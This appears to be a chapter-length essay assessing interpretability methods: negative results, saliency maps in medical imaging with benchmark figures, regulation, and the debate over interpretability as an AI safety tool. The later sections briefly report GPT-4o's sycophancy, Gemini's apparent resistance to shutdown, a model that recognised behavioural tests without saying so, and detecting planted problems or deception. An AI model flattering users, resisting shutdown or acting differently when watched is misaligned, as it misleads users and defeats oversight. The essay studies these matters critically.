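Publishing more negative results would have made little difference to research on saliency maps and attention, because the main critical papers were already famous. It would have helped more with SAEs, where an unknown number of people had probably tried the method on a task, failed and moved on. Separate reports of failure are easy to miss, so they help most when the original paper or the software links to them.

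Psychologists have tried a more direct approach. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited researchers to state publicly that they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) contains 13 signed statements that describe the original findings and why the researchers stopped believing them. Their reasons include mistakes in the analysis, conclusions that did not follow from the data, and analyses chosen after seeing the results.

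The group also anonymously surveyed just over 300 scientists in several disciplines. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of those cases were on the public record. Some respondents had kept quiet because they weren't certain enough, some thought the finding too obscure to matter, and others worried about their co-authors or knew of no suitable place to publish. The respondents chose to take part, so the shares among all scientists could be quite different. Even so, the survey is the best available evidence that most losses of confidence stay private, and there is no obvious reason why interpretability should be an exception.

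In interpretability, signed statements would add little for the leading groups, since DeepMind's posts and Anthropic's 2023 paper already served the same purpose. They could add much more for ordinary users, whose views otherwise go unrecorded. But the modest response to the psychologists' open invitation suggests that few would volunteer, and providing a place to publish removes only one of the obstacles.

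The format would also need to change, because the psychologists' project asked authors to take responsibility for a problem in their own theory or methods. A researcher who trusted attention maps in 2016 and stopped in 2019 may have made no mistake, and should be able to report the change without admitting to one. A useful statement would name the assumption, the evidence that changed the author's mind, what the author still uses the method for, and what result would restore their confidence.

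A record of a dropped assumption fits in a paragraph, and the best place for it would be a dated note attached to the original paper, because newcomers look there. Preprint servers already allow revisions. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the present title makes a narrower claim about metrics. Readers can't learn what changed or why from a new title alone, but they could from a two-sentence note.

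## What people outside the field are left relying on

A note attached to a paper helps only people who read the paper. Doctors, regulators and journalists more often come across an interpretability method in software, a review article or a company's announcement, which would not include the note.

Software libraries can keep a method in use for a long time, whatever specialists think of it, because they make it easy to run. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* (2026) describes five networks that look for a collapsed lung in ultrasound images. To make the networks' decisions interpretable, the researchers added heat maps made with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that they took from MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging. They preferred this variant because it handles saturation better and marks locations more clearly. Those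 are good reasons to choose one version of Grad-CAM over another, but they aren't evidence that either version shows what a network used to reach its decision.

Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions. Heat maps can justify a decision only if they are faithful. If a map highlights the right organ but the network relied on something else, the map gives the doctor a false justification.

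### Measuring heat maps against disease

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. Their co-author Julius Adebayo was also first author of the 2018 randomisation tests, so a specialist helped bring the doubts about these methods to medicine.

The researchers trained classifiers on two public collections of X-rays with the diseased areas marked. One had 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the other had 14,863 for pneumonia. The researchers treated each pixel of a heat map as a separate prediction and scored the map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the diseased area, and recall is the share of the diseased area that the map highlights.

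| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average mask is the average of the marked areas in the training and validation images, so it shows only where the disease usually occurs and ignores the patient's X-ray. XRAI, which scores whole regions of a picture, was the only saliency method that clearly beat it. Grad-CAM did about as well as the mask on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. SmoothGrad located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

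XRAI failed the randomisation test on both collections, although it was the best at locating disease. Grad-CAM passed, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018. Arun and colleagues used a different pass mark, which required randomising the network to change the map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray. Guided backpropagation's changed result also fits Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the outcome depends on the task as well as the method.

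A saliency map can score badly for location and still describe the network accurately. A classifier might recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it. A faithful map would then highlight the drain and score badly. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps were not designed to outline disease, and say they tested them on this because clinical researchers use them for it. They recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease should train a network to do that.

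*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions on a set of X-rays, and three others marked the same X-rays independently. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. It scored a hit when its brightest pixel fell inside the outline. Its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than that of the three radiologists, and 65.9% lower for lung lesions.

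The classifier was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and pacemakers (AUROC 0.969), but Grad-CAM's brightest pixel landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues point out that it is hard to know whether the network or the saliency method caused such misses, and a doctor looking at the map would not know either. The warning also reached the public through a Harvard Medical School news article about the study, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

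### What medical researchers still use and check

Many medical imaging studies offer no explanation of their networks. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found an explanation method in only 40 of 213 studies, and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) found one in 47 of 127. Researchers who offer an explanation often choose Grad-CAM, as they did in 31 of the 47 oral cancer studies. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026), Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues reviewed 61 dental studies and counted 76 uses of an explanation method, 36 of which were Grad-CAM.

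Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests both in 2018 and on chest X-rays, so its popularity does not mean that medicine is relying on a refuted method. But those tests show only that its maps depend on the network's training. Anyone using the maps on dental X-rays still has to check whether they are faithful there, and researchers rarely do.

In 56 of the 61 dental studies, researchers checked whether the highlighted area made anatomical sense, mostly by eye. Only six formally compared it with marked areas. Al-Hammad and colleagues found no study that tested faithfulness, though two used some form of ablation, which a looser definition might have counted. Only one study measured whether clinicians trusted the explanations.

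Cancer researchers also seldom check their explanations with measurements. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies published by the end of 2024, more than half of them in that year, and found that 178 reported no validation of the explanations. Among the rest, 104 relied on experts or users and only 10 on quantitative metrics. These figures cover all kinds of explanation, not just heat maps.

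Mammography researchers may be moving away from saliency maps. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies, of which six used networks designed to be interpretable and five used saliency or similar methods. Nine of the 14 measured the quality of their explanations in some way, but none tested whether the explanations helped radiologists. In a separate benchmark described in the review, the brightest point of three Grad-CAM-style maps fell on the lesion in only 30% to 41% of cases. But locating a lesion is the wrong test for networks that predict cancer several years ahead, because there may be no lesion yet and a faithful map might cover much of the breast.

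Medical reviews do cite the warnings. Al-Hammad and colleagues cite both the 2018 tests and the chest X-ray study by Arun's group. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) observes that researchers often used Grad-CAM because it is easy to visualise, and advises readers not to treat its maps as proof that a model is safe. In this case, then, silence among specialists explains little of why the maps stayed in use. Critics published openly, some of them with radiologists, and many researchers still judged their maps by eye.

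Advice can also lose detail as it moves between fields. A table in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) repeats the 2018 finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the model, though later work showed that this depends on the task. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, recommends covering the highlighted regions and measuring how far the prediction drops. That is much better than judging by eye, but Tomsett and colleagues had found in 2019 that such tests can rank saliency methods inconsistently. A hospital that follows the advice should at least run the same test on an average mask or an edge detector.

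### Whether the maps help doctors

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found that clinicians generally rate heat maps favourably in questionnaires, but that the more rigorous studies are less encouraging. In one of these, a SmoothGrad map added almost nothing to an AI prediction, although even an imperfect map could help doctors if it made them look again at the right place. The 35 neurosurgeons in the study were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

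*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. However, they had already seen the images once before the second reading, which could have improved both figures. A heat map can also reveal what the network predicted, so the gain may have come from the prediction. The neurosurgeons' study is more informative about heat maps because it measured the effect of the prediction separately.

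### What regulators ask for

According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems in products for cancer diagnosis as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks throughout the product's life and meet requirements for transparency, human oversight and robustness. The people who deploy a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

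This requirement describes what users must be able to do and does not prescribe saliency maps. A provider might offer a heat map as part of its answer, but the map alone would not show that a doctor can interpret the output correctly. Fotopoulos and colleagues worry that explanations could become a "checkbox" feature, and ask whether developers are building them for clinicians or to satisfy documentation rules. They do not show that this has happened.

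In the United States, one review counted more than 900 AI-enabled medical devices with marketing approval from the Food and Drug Administration, about three quarters of them for radiology. Among devices with available documentation, only 5% had been tested prospectively, meaning on new cases collected after the study was set up, and 8% had been tested with a human user. These figures show gaps in the public evidence about the devices, but not how many devices use heat maps or whether heat maps influenced regulators' decisions.

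Medical researchers also have reporting guidelines, which tell them what to disclose about an AI system. Al-Hammad and colleagues discuss three (CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI and DECIDE-AI) and note that none is specific to explanations in dental imaging. They found no standard instrument for judging how well a study had evaluated its explanations. A dental researcher could therefore report a study carefully and still have no agreed test for its heat maps.

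### The promise of an MRI for AI

Interpretability has also entered public arguments about whether advanced AI will be safe. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the field's goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote that such a scan would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

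Amodei presented sparse autoencoders as the breakthrough that had made concepts inside models readable. Researchers had used them to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. An outsider could easily take this to mean that researchers had mapped 3% of a model's concepts. But researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder can learn, and the percentage makes sense only if a model has a definite number of concepts. Google DeepMind's team had said a month earlier that it was unsure whether a canonical set of concepts exists. The main text of Amodei's essay does not mention this doubt.

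The essay also describes an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that SAEs trained on ordinary text did not reliably help in a test of this kind. Amodei could not have known that in 2025, and he did acknowledge "a gap from abstract theory to practical value", but readers may remember the essay's MRI comparison and forget this caveat.

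In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued nearly the opposite in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" and listed methods that had not lasted, including saliency maps and SAEs. They also cited a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. A model with terabytes of weights, they argued, is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and any summary will leave out the rare cases where risks often arise.

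The argument about size is a strong objection to explaining a large model completely, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour, such as how a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The claim that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of a network is also too broad. It was true of guided backpropagation in 2018, but not of plain gradients or Grad-CAM.

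Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses these patterns to change a model's behaviour. They call it their own line of work, so they also have a method to promote, and it needs the same scrutiny as the methods they reject. In *AxBench*, steering with a simple direction in activation space did much worse than prompting.

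Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, took a position between these two in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but no longer saw a realistic path to understanding their thoughts deeply and reliably. He now expected interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several, none of them reliable alone. Wiblin suggested that deception might lie in the part of a model that researchers didn't understand, even if that was only 1%. Nanda still thought detecting deception with medium reliability would be extremely helpful.

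Amodei and Nanda therefore disagreed mainly about how reliable the tools could become, and the dates in Amodei's forecast have not yet passed. Anthropic has so far used the tools more modestly than the comparison with a medical scan suggests. For example, they were only one part of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Amodei did not want governments to require such scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should require. He instead proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Disclosure would help outsiders most if companies also reported failed tests and the simpler methods they had compared with interpretability. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. Customers in those industries have particular reason to ask for such comparisons.

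### What to rely on when mistakes are costly

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher who defends the field, considered what he would do if his livelihood and reputation depended on judging a model's risks. In the near term, he would rely on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, partly to support these tests and partly because he expects the tests to eventually stop working as models enter higher-stakes settings.

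Potts cited GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its system prompt (its standing instructions). As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to identify a circuit. Potts saw this as a missed opportunity for interpretability to prove its value for safety, but also listed other areas where interpretability had led to better models.

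Later evidence supports both parts of Potts's answer. Researchers explained Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown without examining its activations. But behavioural tests become less informative when a model recognises them, as Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to do without saying so. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures may miss deception, but say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch what those measures miss. A person liable for a model has reason to use both kinds of evidence, and should not excuse a failed behavioural test because of a reassuring interpretability result.

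### Questions to ask about an interpretability claim

A hospital buyer, regulator or journalist can ask useful questions about an interpretability claim without knowing how to train a network, and the people who make the claim should be able to answer them.

1. **What does the method assume?** A company that reports how many concepts it found in a model should be able to explain what counts as one concept, and whether a larger dictionary would have produced a different number.
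2. **Which simple method did it beat?** For a heat map that is supposed to locate disease, the comparison should include an average mask and a network trained to find the disease.
3. **What does it find in a network that has learned nothing?** If the explanation looks just as convincing, its appearance is poor evidence about the trained network.
4. **Did anyone test it on cases like these?** In the lung CT study, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the lesion 91% of the time, compared with 41% in the mammography benchmark. A result from one kind of image can be a poor guide to another.
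5. **What else could explain the result?** Nanda gives the example of "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A model may stop giving the information because training has suppressed it, and someone with full access to the model may be able to recover it. Anyone deciding whether to release the model's weights needs to know which has happened.
6. **Do its authors still use the method, and for what?** It is worth checking their posts and talks as well as their papers, or writing to them. If they have stopped, ask why.
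7. **What would happen if the explanation were wrong?** A misleading heat map may cost a researcher an afternoon. If a doctor uses it to overrule a correct diagnosis, the patient bears the cost, so the hospital should first see evidence that doctors make better decisions with the map than with the prediction alone.
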